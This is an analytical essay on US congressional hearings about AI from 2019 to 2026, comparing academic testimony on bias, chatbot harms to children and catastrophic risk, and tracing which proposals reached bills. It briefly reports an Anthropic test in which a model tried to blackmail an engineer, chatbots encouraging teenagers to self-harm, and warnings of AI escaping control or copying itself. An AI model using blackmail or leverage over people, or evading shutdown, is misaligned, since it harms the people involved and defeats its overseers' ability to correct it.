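Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed broad AI regulation. Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon testified at the committee's September 2023 hearing on transparency in AI. In a written statement for that hearing, Cruz warned against letting fear of new technology create a new regulatory structure, according to the committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*. At a hearing on AI and privacy on 11 July 2024, he contrasted European regulation with American "entrepreneurial freedom".

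The privacy bill behind that second hearing had already lost its language on AI and civil rights in the House. Axios (2024) attributed the removal to Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, did not name him but said she hoped the person responsible would reconsider.

Cruz addressed discrimination more directly on 31 July 2024, when the committee marked up a bill to establish the government's AI Safety Institute in law. He proposed an amendment directing the president to forbid any agency rule or guidance saying that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", Transformer reported. The amendment also barred guidance saying that one race or sex is inherently superior to another, according to MeriTalk. Few members of either party would defend such guidance, but the ban on calling for equitable design would have affected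 ordinary work on biased software.

The committee adopted the amendment by voice vote. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Brown professor who had testified to the Senate about automated decisions in March 2023, wrote that the amendment would gut President Biden's executive order on AI and any future federal action, according to IT Brew (2024). A committee spokesperson replied that Cantwell had accepted the change to avoid giving Cruz a platform and expected many chances to fix the bill.

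The voice vote did not record how each senator voted, so it is poor evidence that Democrats had lost interest in discrimination. Republicans were not united on the bill as a whole. Todd Young of Indiana had sponsored it with Cantwell, while Cruz had filed another amendment to replace the entire text, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). The bill did not become law.

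Cruz became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025. In *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, a committee press release about a privacy nonprofit, his office criticised a Texas bill for regulating "so-called 'algorithmic discrimination'". That July President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral.

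### A Republican chair who named bias

On 6 December 2023, Nancy Mace of South Carolina took a different position from Cruz when she chaired a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on Biden's executive order. She listed dangers her subcommittee had examined, including cyberattacks, threats to privacy, AI-made images of child abuse, and "the risk of personal harm to individuals from unchecked algorithmic bias". According to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), she also approved of the order's general approach of addressing risky uses of AI instead of regulating the technology itself.

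Two academics on her panel spoke about discrimination but wanted different remedies. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, called the possibility that ChatGPT could help make bioweapons "more speculative" and said wrongly denied loans and biased hiring software were very real. He wanted a compulsory system for reporting harm from AI but opposed licences for developers of general-purpose models, which he said would concentrate power and obstruct safety research. He also thought the government should avoid needless procedure, such as giving everyone the right to a human review, given that the Postal Service had used software to read zip codes since 1965.

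Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard, listed in the printed record as the minority witness, wanted government agencies to meet a stricter standard before using AI in high-risk situations. They would have to show that a system worked better than an equal investment in improving the existing process, and check in advance for biased results. She modeled this standard on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision on aptitude tests for jobs. Under that decision, a test can count as discrimination if it shuts out one race without good reason, even if the employer did not intend that.

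Ho is not labeled a minority witness, so the Republicans probably invited him. His testimony suggests that a professor could discuss biased software with a Republican majority, at least when the proposed remedy was light. Chowdhury's legal model later became more partisan. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop, as far as the law allowed, enforcing rules based on unintended discrimination. Mace spoke before both that order and the Gemini episode, so her statement is not evidence of what Republican chairs would say now.

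### Warnings of catastrophe, 2023 to 2025

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, both took Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio seriously in July 2023, and two months later they proposed a plan for licensing AI companies. Their reasons differed somewhat, since Blumenthal wanted a strong regulator, while Hawley preferred lawsuits and was at least as worried about corporate power. That November another Republican, Ron Johnson, took the idea that AI might destroy humanity more seriously than did Shannon Vallor, the philosopher he was questioning.

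Some conservatives outside Congress shared the concern. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Mace's subcommittee in December that he was "particularly impressed" by the part of Biden's order on models that could help create biological agents or cyber weapons. He also warned that too much focus on hypothetical harms might slow the government's use of AI. He therefore supported safety tests for the most powerful models but opposed caution about ordinary ones.

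Cruz rejected the warnings at the July 2024 markup, saying that AI's existential dangers were "all theoretical" and that nobody had seen such damage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He accused wealthy companies of exaggerating the danger, placing former employees in government to write the rules, then applauding the new bureaucracy that protected them from competitors. He mocked the idea that this bureaucracy would stop AI from spreading disinformation, promoting bias, speeding up climate change and annihilating the human race.

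That list treats both academic concerns as excuses for regulation. Vallor had made a similar accusation against the companies eight months earlier, but she concluded that they needed stricter rules. Cruz was right in 2024 that nobody had seen an existential catastrophe, but Bengio's case for acting early did not depend on one having happened. In May 2025, Cruz called the prospect of losing the AI race to China "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

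### The events of 2026

Only two of the five events below were formal hearings. At the other three, members or invited experts discussed AI without following hearing procedures.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Formal hearing? | Academic speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | "Less Hype, More Help", Senate Commerce subcommittee | Yes | None |
| 16 April | Roundtable, House Oversight subcommittee | No | Spencer Overton (George Washington University) |
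| Spring | Panel convened by Senator Bernie Sanders | No | AI researchers, including one in Beijing |
| 16 September | Private briefing convened by Sanders | No | Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto, emeritus), Max Tegmark (MIT) |
| 30 September | Hearing on "rogue" AI, Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Yes | Paul Ohm (Georgetown) |

Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, chaired the March hearing. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes it as a deliberate move away from doomsday scenarios. Three of the four witnesses came from companies working in medical imaging, robotics and industrial software. The Siemens witness reported that AI had halved machine downtime. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, the fourth witness, was less satisfied, because the country had missed a 2019 goal of doubling its funding for AI research.

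The panel included no one to warn about extinction and no specialist in discrimination. Budd's choice of witnesses is therefore better evidence that he preferred industry than that he preferred one academic warning over the other. He was working with a Democrat, John Fetterman, on a bill to create automated laboratories, so enthusiasm for AI also crossed party lines.

The mood at the April roundtable was more anxious. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to seriously fund safety research. Overton, a law professor, told members that constituents were relying on them, not on companies, for protection.

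Members of the same party reacted very differently, according to the account from Rep. Min's office. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, hoped that AI would cure diseases but had no faith that Congress would act before "the house is on fire". Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if nobody addressed AI's effects on ordinary people. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, worried about energy use and the military use of AI in the war with Iran.

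Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, addressed the risk of extinction more directly. Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), dated 1 May, appears to describe his spring panel. One researcher said that estimates of a 10–20% chance of catastrophe were not exaggerated, and that his team's recent paper suggested the risk could be much higher if development continued without regulation. The speaker in Beijing said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could be made safe. AI software wrote the Citizen Portal summary and gave that speaker two different surnames, so its wording needs checking against the video.

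The summary calls the event a hearing of the Senate health, education, labour and pensions committee, but Sanders was the committee's ranking member, and normally only the Republican chair could call a hearing. Not being chair probably also explains the format of his September briefing. Curi (2026) reported beforehand, in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, that he would have an hour on Capitol Hill to present what he called "extraordinary dangers". Stan noted that the programme had no speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Schumer's 2023 forum had given company executives a prominent place.

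Cirrone reported afterwards that Tegmark thought concern about AI was finally getting attention in Washington. But Tegmark had spent years trying to bring that about, and no transcript shows how Republican senators responded to him.

Better evidence of an unusual alliance came that same month, when Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both appeared at a conference about putting humans first. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) contrasted this growing cooperation with Trump's wish to accelerate AI. Bannon holds no office, but *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators of both parties were also preparing a safety bill. Two weeks after the briefing, the subject returned to a formal hearing, chaired by Hawley, a Republican.

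### Is only one kind of testimony partisan?

Civil rights testimony has mostly divided the parties in recent years, but it did not in 2019, when Jordan repeated the academics' point about African Americans in his own questions. Professors had by then published much of their evidence on unequal errors, and Republicans accepted it. The parties seem to have split later over the remedy, especially when it required companies or agencies to aim for equitable results.

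Republicans were divided over catastrophic risk, so the two parties did not agree about it. Hawley and Crane took the danger seriously, while Cruz thought it was a pretext for regulation. Democrats have been more receptive on the whole, but they disagree about how far to go. A week after his briefing, Sanders proposed banning superintelligence with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A ban is much more drastic than the licences Blumenthal wanted.

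Republicans may have been cool towards present-harms witnesses partly because the witnesses were academics. Research on earlier hearings, described above, found that Republicans engaged less than Democrats with the analysis of university witnesses in general. To separate this effect from that of the subject, researchers would need to compare how Republicans at similar hearings questioned professors who testified about present harms and professors who testified about catastrophic risk. That is difficult because few hearings have been mainly about loss of control.

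Polls show little difference between the parties in general worry about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. A larger share of Republicans (54%) than Democrats (36%) had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. Trump was president at the time, which may account for much of that gap. Gallup found the same year that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. None of these questions compared discrimination with extinction, so the polls cannot show whether voters are more divided over one than the other.

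Votes in Congress are also limited evidence of how members received each kind of testimony. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The freeze threatened Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as well as laws protecting children and musicians. A Republican could have voted to remove it to protect Tennessee's musicians while still opposing Colorado's law.

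## How did child safety and competition with China change academic testimony after 2024?

In 2025 and 2026, committees spent less time asking academics how to regulate AI in general and turned to two subjects that worried both parties, the effect of chatbots on children and competition with China. At the chatbot hearings, psychiatrists, psychologists and privacy researchers extended the case about present harms to a new group, children. The hearings about China had few or no academic witnesses, but members of Congress and witnesses from companies and think tanks still raised the risk of losing control of AI.

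### Titles and witness lists before and after

The table compares selected hearings held by the same committees or their subcommittees.

| Committee | 2023–24 hearings and academics | 2025–26 hearings and academics |
|---|---|---|
| House Oversight | "Advances in AI": Mądry, Hickok; "White House Policy on AI": Ho, Chowdhury | "Shaping Tomorrow": none |
| Senate Judiciary | "Oversight of AI" series: Marcus, Bengio, Russell and others | "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots": Prinstein (doubtful case) |
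| House Science | "Balancing Knowledge and Governance": Bender | DeepSeek: Stoyanovich; scientific discovery: Tao |
| Senate Homeland Security | Philosophy of AI: Acemoglu, Hu, Vallor | "Rogue AI": Ohm |
| Senate Commerce | Transparency in AI: Krishnan | "Less Hype, More Help": none |

Party control explains only part of the change. Republicans took over the Senate in January 2025, but they had run the House since 2023, and Nancy Mace chaired the same Oversight subcommittee in both periods.

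Several of the new hearing titles were about leadership, including the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (21 May 2025). None of the four witnesses listed by Tech Policy Press appeared for a university. They came from the AI Now Institute, the R Street Institute (a think tank), the US Chamber of Commerce and an investment firm.

The academics' fields changed too. At the principal hearings listed earlier and the one where Margaret Hu testified, academics made 11 appearances in 2023–24, and computer scientists made three of those. In 2025–26 there were four appearances, by a psychiatrist, a privacy researcher, a law professor and a mathematician. These numbers are small, and they exclude Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who testified about DeepSeek.

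### Three parents and a psychologist

On 16 September 2025 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held what Lima-Strong called lawmakers' first major hearing on the safety of chatbots. Most of the time went to three parents. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son and Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said a chatbot had encouraged her teenage son to harm himself and turned him against his family. All three parents had sued the chatbot companies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Doe said one company had argued that a contract her son accepted at 15 limited its liability to $100.

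Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association (APA), presented the science. It is doubtful whether he counts as an academic, because Hawley introduced him only by that job, his statement names no university post, and he spoke for an organisation. Two weeks earlier the APA had sent another official, Wright, to a House health subcommittee, where a witness from Stanford's medical school also testified. Both Wright (2025), in *Examining Opportunities to Advance American Health Care*, and Prinstein urged that AI should "augment, not replace" professional judgement.

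In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein (2025) based his argument on how adolescents develop. The parts of the brain that drive cravings for attention and approval mature quickly at puberty, while the part that restrains impulses does not fully mature until the mid-20s. A chatbot that is always available and nearly always agrees is therefore hard for a teenager to stop using. Time spent with it replaces practice with other people, including the small disagreements that teach compromise. Studies have linked teenagers' friendships to their health, income and lifespan decades later, so he expected the loss of practice to do lasting damage.

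The research on adolescent brains and friendships predates chatbots. Researchers did not yet know whether chatbots displace enough friendship to cause lasting damage. When Katie Britt asked about long-term effects, Prinstein told her that researchers "desperately" needed to study them. He also acknowledged in his written statement that several of the papers he cited were preprints or used preliminary data.

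Some of his evidence was weaker than it sounded. He told senators that almost half of young children interacted with AI daily, but in writing he applied that figure to voice assistants, which a family may use mainly to play music. He reported that adolescents who used AI for companionship were lonelier, but lonely teenagers may be more likely to seek it out. He also said many young people were more likely to trust AI than their parents or teachers. In a survey another witness cited two months later, about half of teenagers said they distrusted information or advice from AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners.

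He asked Congress to:

- stop chatbots from presenting themselves as psychologists or therapists;
- require frequent reminders that the user is talking to a machine;
- require independent tests for harm to children before release;
- ban the sale of children's data and settle who is liable when AI causes harm;
- pay for long-term research by scientists without conflicts of interest.

In later written answers, *Questions for the Record for Dr. Mitch Prinstein*, Prinstein (2025) explained that for this research, scientists would need to link records of people's chatbot use, with their consent, to surveys or health records. That would help show whether heavy use comes before or after loneliness.

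The senators mostly asked Prinstein clinical questions. Dick Durbin asked what warning signs parents should look for, and Prinstein answered that any sudden change in mood or behaviour was a reason to see a licensed professional. Hawley spent his whole first turn questioning Doe.

### What the psychiatrists and the privacy researcher found

The House Energy and Commerce oversight subcommittee held a hearing on chatbots on 18 November 2025, at which no parents testified. John Torous, an associate professor of psychiatry at Harvard Medical School, and Jennifer King, a privacy fellow at a Stanford institute, were academics. Marlynn Wei, a psychiatrist with a practice in New York, also testified but listed no university post.

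Torous (2025), in *Innovation with Integrity*, cited OpenAI's figure that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That is roughly one in 800 users, based on the nearly 800 million weekly users reported in a briefing by the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Republican staff, *Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations Hearing on November 18, 2025* (2025). The figure does not measure how many of these people ChatGPT helped or harmed, and Torous said that researchers could do little to find out without the companies' data.

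Wei (2025), in *Innovation with Integrity*, gave the clearest measurements. In one study, AI companions responded much worse to simulated health emergencies involving adolescents than general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT did.

| Response to a mental health emergency | AI companions | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overall | 22% | 83% |
| Escalated the situation appropriately | 40% | 90% |
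| Referred the user to suitable care | 11% | 73% |

Like Joy Buolamwini's audit of facial recognition, this test compares products on the same task, and the size of the gap between them suggests that the worse ones could improve. But it measures answers to invented cases, and a bad answer does not always lead to an injury.

The two psychiatrists read the evidence on chatbots' benefits differently. Wei called a trial of the chatbot Therabot promising, because symptoms of depression fell by 51% in eight weeks among people who could use it. Torous cited a published letter criticising the same trial. Its control group was a waiting list, he said, and "everything beats a waitlist control". People often feel better when they get any attention or expect help, so the trial cannot show that the chatbot's therapy caused the improvement. Wei acknowledged the weakness in a footnote. She also cited a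 review of 18 trials in which chatbots reduced depression and anxiety after eight weeks but had no significant benefit at three months.

In her statement, Wei supported telling users that a chatbot is not human, but said little or no research suggested that such notices reduced dependence or overuse. It was also uncertain whether age checks worked. Notices and age limits had been among the main requests at the Senate hearing, so Congress could have passed both without knowing whether they would protect anyone.

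*Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (King, 2025) described a study of the privacy policies of six leading American developers. All six used people's conversations to train their models by default, and at least two did not appear to let users refuse. Half appeared to keep the conversations indefinitely. Only one explicitly said it tried to remove identifying details before training. Some did not say how they treated data from children aged 13 and over. Because the study relied on written policies, King and her colleagues could not verify everything the companies did. She warned that models can memorise training data and repeat it word for word, although researchers had so far demonstrated this with text from the internet, not private chats.

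King wanted developers to leave conversations out of training unless users agreed, delete those about health by default, and publish measures of harm. Torous wanted government money for fast, neutral research and clearer rules from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He said companies could avoid the FDA's medical-device rules by advertising help with "stress" instead of anxiety.

Republican members asked mainly about children. In excerpts from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on O&I Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbots*, Rick Allen asked what safeguards could prevent unhealthy attachments. Torous compared a safe chatbot to a self-help book that stops when the subject becomes too personal and refers the reader to a person. Russ Fulcher worried about chatbots teaching children right and wrong, and Wei replied that nobody knew the long-term effects.

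### How this continued the case about present harms

The witnesses in 2025 asked for much of what Buolamwini and Meredith Whittaker requested in 2019, including independent testing, disclosure and protection from misuse of personal data. In both years, the companies held the information outsiders needed to measure the harm.

The facial recognition hearings had focused on harm to women and Black people, while the later hearings focused on harm to children. Every member of Congress has constituents with children, and Britt and Hawley spoke as parents. Legislators could also support a law protecting children without accepting any particular account of racial inequality, so the "woke AI" complaint had less force against it. Durbin, a Democrat, said that online child safety was one of the few issues that united the Judiciary Committee.

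It was harder, though, to establish that a chatbot caused a suicide than that facial recognition software caused a wrongful arrest. Investigators can trace the arrest to a false match, but a suicide usually has several causes, and a court must work out what the chatbot contributed.

Congress can also keep children away from a product, a remedy it does not have for harms tied to race or sex, but this would not protect adults. Raine told senators that he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way it had talked to his son. The House briefing described a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT may have worsened his paranoia, and a 76-year-old man who died trying to visit a chatbot he thought was a woman.

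### Loss of control at a hearing about winning

In June 2025 the House select committee on China held a hearing titled "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who ran a defence think tank. Mahnken came closest to being an academic, as he has also taught strategy at Johns Hopkins University.

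In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi went through the video and found that most of the talk was about beating China. But Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a film clip of what he called a rogue AI army and said that no country should release advanced AI until it knew the system was safe. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark talked about the value of testing, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

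Beall described a race with China for military and economic advantage and a second race, which he called "humanity against time", in which any country that built superintelligence might lose control of it. He supported competing with China but also suggested limited talks on shared dangers. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked what an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions should cover. Beall began with missiles and autonomous weapons, and his time ran out just after he turned to superintelligence.

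Mahnken was the witness least worried about losing control of AI. When Dunn asked him how Congress might go wrong as AI approached human ability, he named weak export controls and too much regulation. In 2023 two professors, Russell and Bengio, had explained loss of control to senators. At this hearing an advocate and a company executive, Clark, explained it instead. Clark had a commercial reason to be reassuring, and he told members that safety would help American firms sell AI, as airbags had helped sell cars.

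### Consumer protection and the race with China

Mace's House Oversight subcommittee met on 17 September 2025, the day after the parents testified in the Senate. The witnesses were Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution. None was listed with a university post. Turner Lee, the minority witness, is a sociologist but testified as a think-tank fellow. The academic appearances counted earlier included no sociologists.

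According to the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), Turner Lee said that if beating China was the main goal, consumer protection would "fall to the wayside". She named voice-cloning scams against older people, biased lending decisions and lost jobs, and called for human oversight, disclosure and independent audits. She was sceptical of existential threats "for the foreseeable future" because too little was known. She wanted researchers to monitor unknown dangers while Congress dealt with the present ones.

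In the first round of questions, Shontel Brown, the senior Democrat, questioned only Turner Lee, first about historical inequities and then about preparing workers for AI and setting guardrails on its use. Mace questioned only the other two witnesses. When Turner Lee urged caution about the environmental effects of data centres on disadvantaged communities, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, said he personally would not care about that and added, "I want to win."

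Mace asked Hammond for his biggest concern about AI that builds its own successors. He answered, "That we lose control in some manner." He wanted the government to watch the most advanced models closely, invest in research on controlling them, and tighten limits on chip sales to China. Hammond also predicted that AI agents would manage tasks as long as a full working day within eight to 14 months. METR's estimate of the task length the best model could manage passed a full working day in about six months, although the estimate had a wide margin of error.

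### Did the witnesses change, or did their message?

The evidence suggests that testimony changed because committees invited academics who already worked on the subjects they wanted to hear about. There is less support for the explanation that academics adapted their message to a Republican Congress.

Neither Torous nor Prinstein had dropped an earlier subject to suit the new majority. Torous's team published its first review of mental health chatbots in July 2019, when Congress was asking about facial recognition. Prinstein testified to the Judiciary Committee about social media and the adolescent brain in February 2023, under a Democratic chairman.

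Mace's subcommittee shows the same pattern. The Democrats' witnesses in its March and December 2023 hearings and in September 2025 were Merve Hickok, Rumman Chowdhury and Turner Lee, who all spoke about fairness. The Republicans' choices changed more. In 2023 they invited Aleksander Mądry and probably Daniel Ho, both professors. In 2025 they chose the head of a trade association and Hammond, a think-tank economist who had also testified in December 2023.

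Some witnesses seem to have adapted their wording more than their requests, which remained demanding. Torous promised rules that would create "genuine competition" without choosing winners, and Turner Lee defended immigration and research funding as ways of "maintaining our edge". Prinstein called the loss of a shared sense of reality a matter of national security.

Events outside Congress also contributed to the hearing. Parents had sued, journalists had published Meta's internal rules on chatbots' conversations with children, and millions of teenagers were using chatbots. Durbin and Richard Blumenthal were as eager as Hawley to act, so a Democratic Senate would probably have held a similar hearing.

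### What was gained and what dropped out

Child safety gave witnesses on present harms a sympathetic audience in both parties and common ground with people worried about more powerful AI. IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* reported growing agreement between child-safety advocates and AI safety groups, and all five witnesses at the Senate hearing wanted some form of safety testing. Raine complained that OpenAI had squeezed months of tests on one model into a week to beat its competitors. Insiders had described the same commercial pressure to senators in September 2024.

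Discrimination got less attention. Prinstein's written statement has a section on bias, which mentions the higher error rates of facial recognition on women and people of colour, and a health care algorithm that used past spending as a measure of illness. Black patients had historically spent less on care, so the algorithm underestimated how sick they were. He mentioned none of this in his opening statement, perhaps because he had only five minutes. The Republican briefing for the November hearing listed biased training data among the risks of chatbots, but as a danger to users' beliefs and mental health, not to their chances of getting a job or a loan.

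Academics also warned about catastrophe less often. None of the principal hearings between September 2024 and September 2026 had an academic who testified mainly about loss of control. The subject still came up in the China hearings, but no professor explained the technical problem or how uncertain the forecasts were.

Concerns about child safety and competition with China also led to opposing positions on state AI laws. Fabrizio wanted a ten-year pause in enforcing them, arguing that small companies could not follow a thousand different rules while competing with China. At the Senate hearing the day before, Amy Klobuchar had asked the witnesses whether stopping states from regulating AI was a good idea, and none said yes. Miller (2025) reported in *US Democrats criticize attempts to block state AI laws* that Democrats at the November hearing criticised Republicans for discussing chatbot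 safety while reportedly preparing to override state AI laws.

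## What did legislators take from each group?

Bills on facial recognition and automated decisions include several remedies that witnesses on present harms asked for, though some of those remedies were already before Congress when the witnesses testified. Senators who heard Russell and Bengio testify later proposed licences and federal testing for powerful models, but left out most of the emergency powers the two professors wanted. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

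### How to trace influence

Members sometimes quote witnesses. In July 2023 Russell reminded senators that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would one day take control. He compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to announce their arrival. Minutes later, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, Blumenthal said Congress had to be "back in the office to answer that email". The remark shows that Blumenthal was listening but not that Russell changed his views, because he had already called for a new agency in his opening statement, though he had read the witnesses' submissions by then.

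The evidence is better when a sponsor says where an idea came from. At the same hearing, Blumenthal said panelists had told him that Section 230, the law that shields social media companies from lawsuits over users' posts, should not apply to AI. He said he and Hawley had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act "based on that feedback". He did not name the panelists, so the bill cannot be credited to any particular academic.

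Usually the only evidence that legislators took an idea from a witness is that a bill repeats the witness's definition or remedy. But the bill and the testimony may share a source, such as a research paper or an earlier bill, or the bill may be older than the testimony. A chair may also have invited the witness because the two already agreed.

Witnesses can also endorse ideas that a senator raised first. Blumenthal described how aviation regulators collect reports of failures, then asked whether AI companies should have to report theirs. The transcript records the witnesses nodding, and Bengio said, "Absolutely." They had also nodded when Blumenthal hoped they would support letting people sue AI companies. Anyone searching the record later would find three experts in favour of both ideas he raised.

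Most of the academics who testified wanted some form of outside testing, so a bill that requires it could have drawn on any of them or on none. A rare phrase or an unusual threshold is better evidence of a bill's source, provided that nobody else used it first.

### Present harms: facial recognition and algorithmic accountability

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the first Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019, six weeks before Buolamwini first testified, so it could not have drawn on that year's hearings. The bill would have required large companies to assess their automated decision systems for bias, inaccuracy and threats to privacy. When Meredith Whittaker asked the House Science Committee for such assessments in June, she was supporting an idea already before Congress.

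Her influence may have come earlier, through research. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute published a plan for algorithmic impact assessments that Whittaker wrote with three co-authors. The plan covered public agencies, and the Act's sponsors may have adapted it for companies. They may also have copied environmental impact assessments, which are much older. *Gender Shades* had also reached the Senate without a hearing, when Kamala Harris and several other senators cited it in September 2018 in letters to federal agencies about bias in facial analysis.

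The sponsors reintroduced the Act in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and two changes in the 2022 version resemble requests made in the testimony. The 2019 version let companies decide whether to publish their assessments, while the 2022 version required reports to the Federal Trade Commission and a public register. Whittaker had asked for public disclosure. The 2022 version also required companies to check how well a system works for combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together. Buolamwini had asked the government to report facial recognition accuracy in this way. Other researchers and advocacy groups had three years to press the same points, so her testimony is only one plausible source.

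The facial recognition bills followed the hearings more closely.

| Bill | Introduced | Testimony it resembles | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act | July 2019 | Buolamwini on Brooklyn tenants fighting a face-recognition entry system | Clarke, a sponsor, represented part of Brooklyn |
| Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act | November 2019 | Ferguson's proposal for court approval, modelled on wiretap law | Required a court order only for tracking that lasted more than 72 hours |
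| Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act | June 2020 and June 2021 | Buolamwini's call for a moratorium | Bound federal agencies, and put pressure on local police only through grants |

The difference in the second row is large. Ferguson's probable-cause rule applied even to a single search for a suspect. Under the bill, officers could have identified someone at a protest without asking a judge, as long as they did not then track the person for more than three days.

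The case for an academic source is strongest for the moratorium bill. It would have stopped federal use until Congress passed a law expressly allowing it. Like Buolamwini's written statement, it made the end of the ban depend on new rules rather than better technology. Any such law would have had to set accuracy standards by gender, skin colour and age. Civil rights statutes have long listed colour beside race, but it is unusual to list skin colour and omit race, and *Gender Shades* had measured skin type. One of the bill's sponsors, Ayanna Pressley, sat on the committee that heard Buolamwini in May 2019.

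Testimony explains the timing less well. The sponsors introduced the bill on 25 June 2020, a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and a day after *The New York Times* reported the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had limited their sales of facial recognition earlier that month. Without those events, the sponsors might have waited or never acted.

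### Catastrophic risk: the framework of September 2023

Six weeks after Russell and Bengio testified, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a one-page framework listing what an AI law should contain. Blumenthal's office published the text. The table compares the framework with what witnesses had asked for.

| Measure | In the framework? | Who had raised it | Concern it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
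| Licences for advanced general-purpose models | Yes, with GPT-4 as the example | Marcus, Altman, Russell, Bengio | Both |
| Licences for models in high-risk uses | Yes, with facial recognition as the example | Montgomery, who called licences possible for some tools | Present harms |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes, with a public database | Venkatasubramanian, then Blumenthal himself | Both |
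| Notice that a user is dealing with AI | Yes | Russell, among others | Present harms |
| Human review of automated decisions | Yes | The White House blueprint that Venkatasubramanian helped write | Present harms |
| Lawsuits over privacy and civil rights violations | Yes | Hawley | Present harms |
| Shut-off mechanism | No | Russell, Bengio | Catastrophic risk |
| Compulsory recall | No | Russell | Both |
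| Public research on defences against rogue AI | No | Bengio | Catastrophic risk |

Licensing was the professors' most visible request that legislators kept, but others had made it first. In his July opening statement, Blumenthal listed it as part of a consensus that he said built on the previous hearing, where Marcus and Altman testified. Hawley was already circulating five principles for AI legislation, focused on guardrails for companies, by 7 June, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023).

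The senators chose GPT-4 as an example, which suggests that they did not simply adopt Altman's plan. His plan exempted existing models, while Marcus's would have covered a widely released product built on GPT-4.

The meaning of "safety brakes" changed between July and September. In July, Blumenthal used the term for Russell's proposed requirement to be able to terminate an AI system, and said that Microsoft had coined it. In the September framework, safety brakes include telling people when AI is making a decision about them and giving them a right to human review. These measures would help someone denied a loan by a program, but they would not stop a program from copying itself to other computers. The framework did not contain the shutdown proposal, so a reader who searched only for the phrase would wrongly conclude that the senators had accepted it.

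Bengio had organised his July testimony around four things governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, whether it does what its makers intend, how capable it is, and how much it can affect the world. The framework dealt with access through licences and export controls, and with intended behaviour through testing before release. It set no limit on capability or computing power. Its limits on what AI may do targeted particular harms, such as sexual deepfakes and election interference, and it did not ban AI control of nuclear weapons. Blumenthal and Russell had both favoured limits on nuclear uses in July. Blumenthal had also opened that hearing by saying a new agency should invest in research on countermeasures, so he dropped some catastrophic-risk proposals that he had supported.

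Russell may not have minded the attention to present harms. His written statement asked for a framework that could adapt to growing risks "while responding to present harms", and his first example of a risk from existing systems was bias. He would more likely have objected to the lack of a recall power, which he had called one of his two main recommendations when Hawley asked what Congress should do first.

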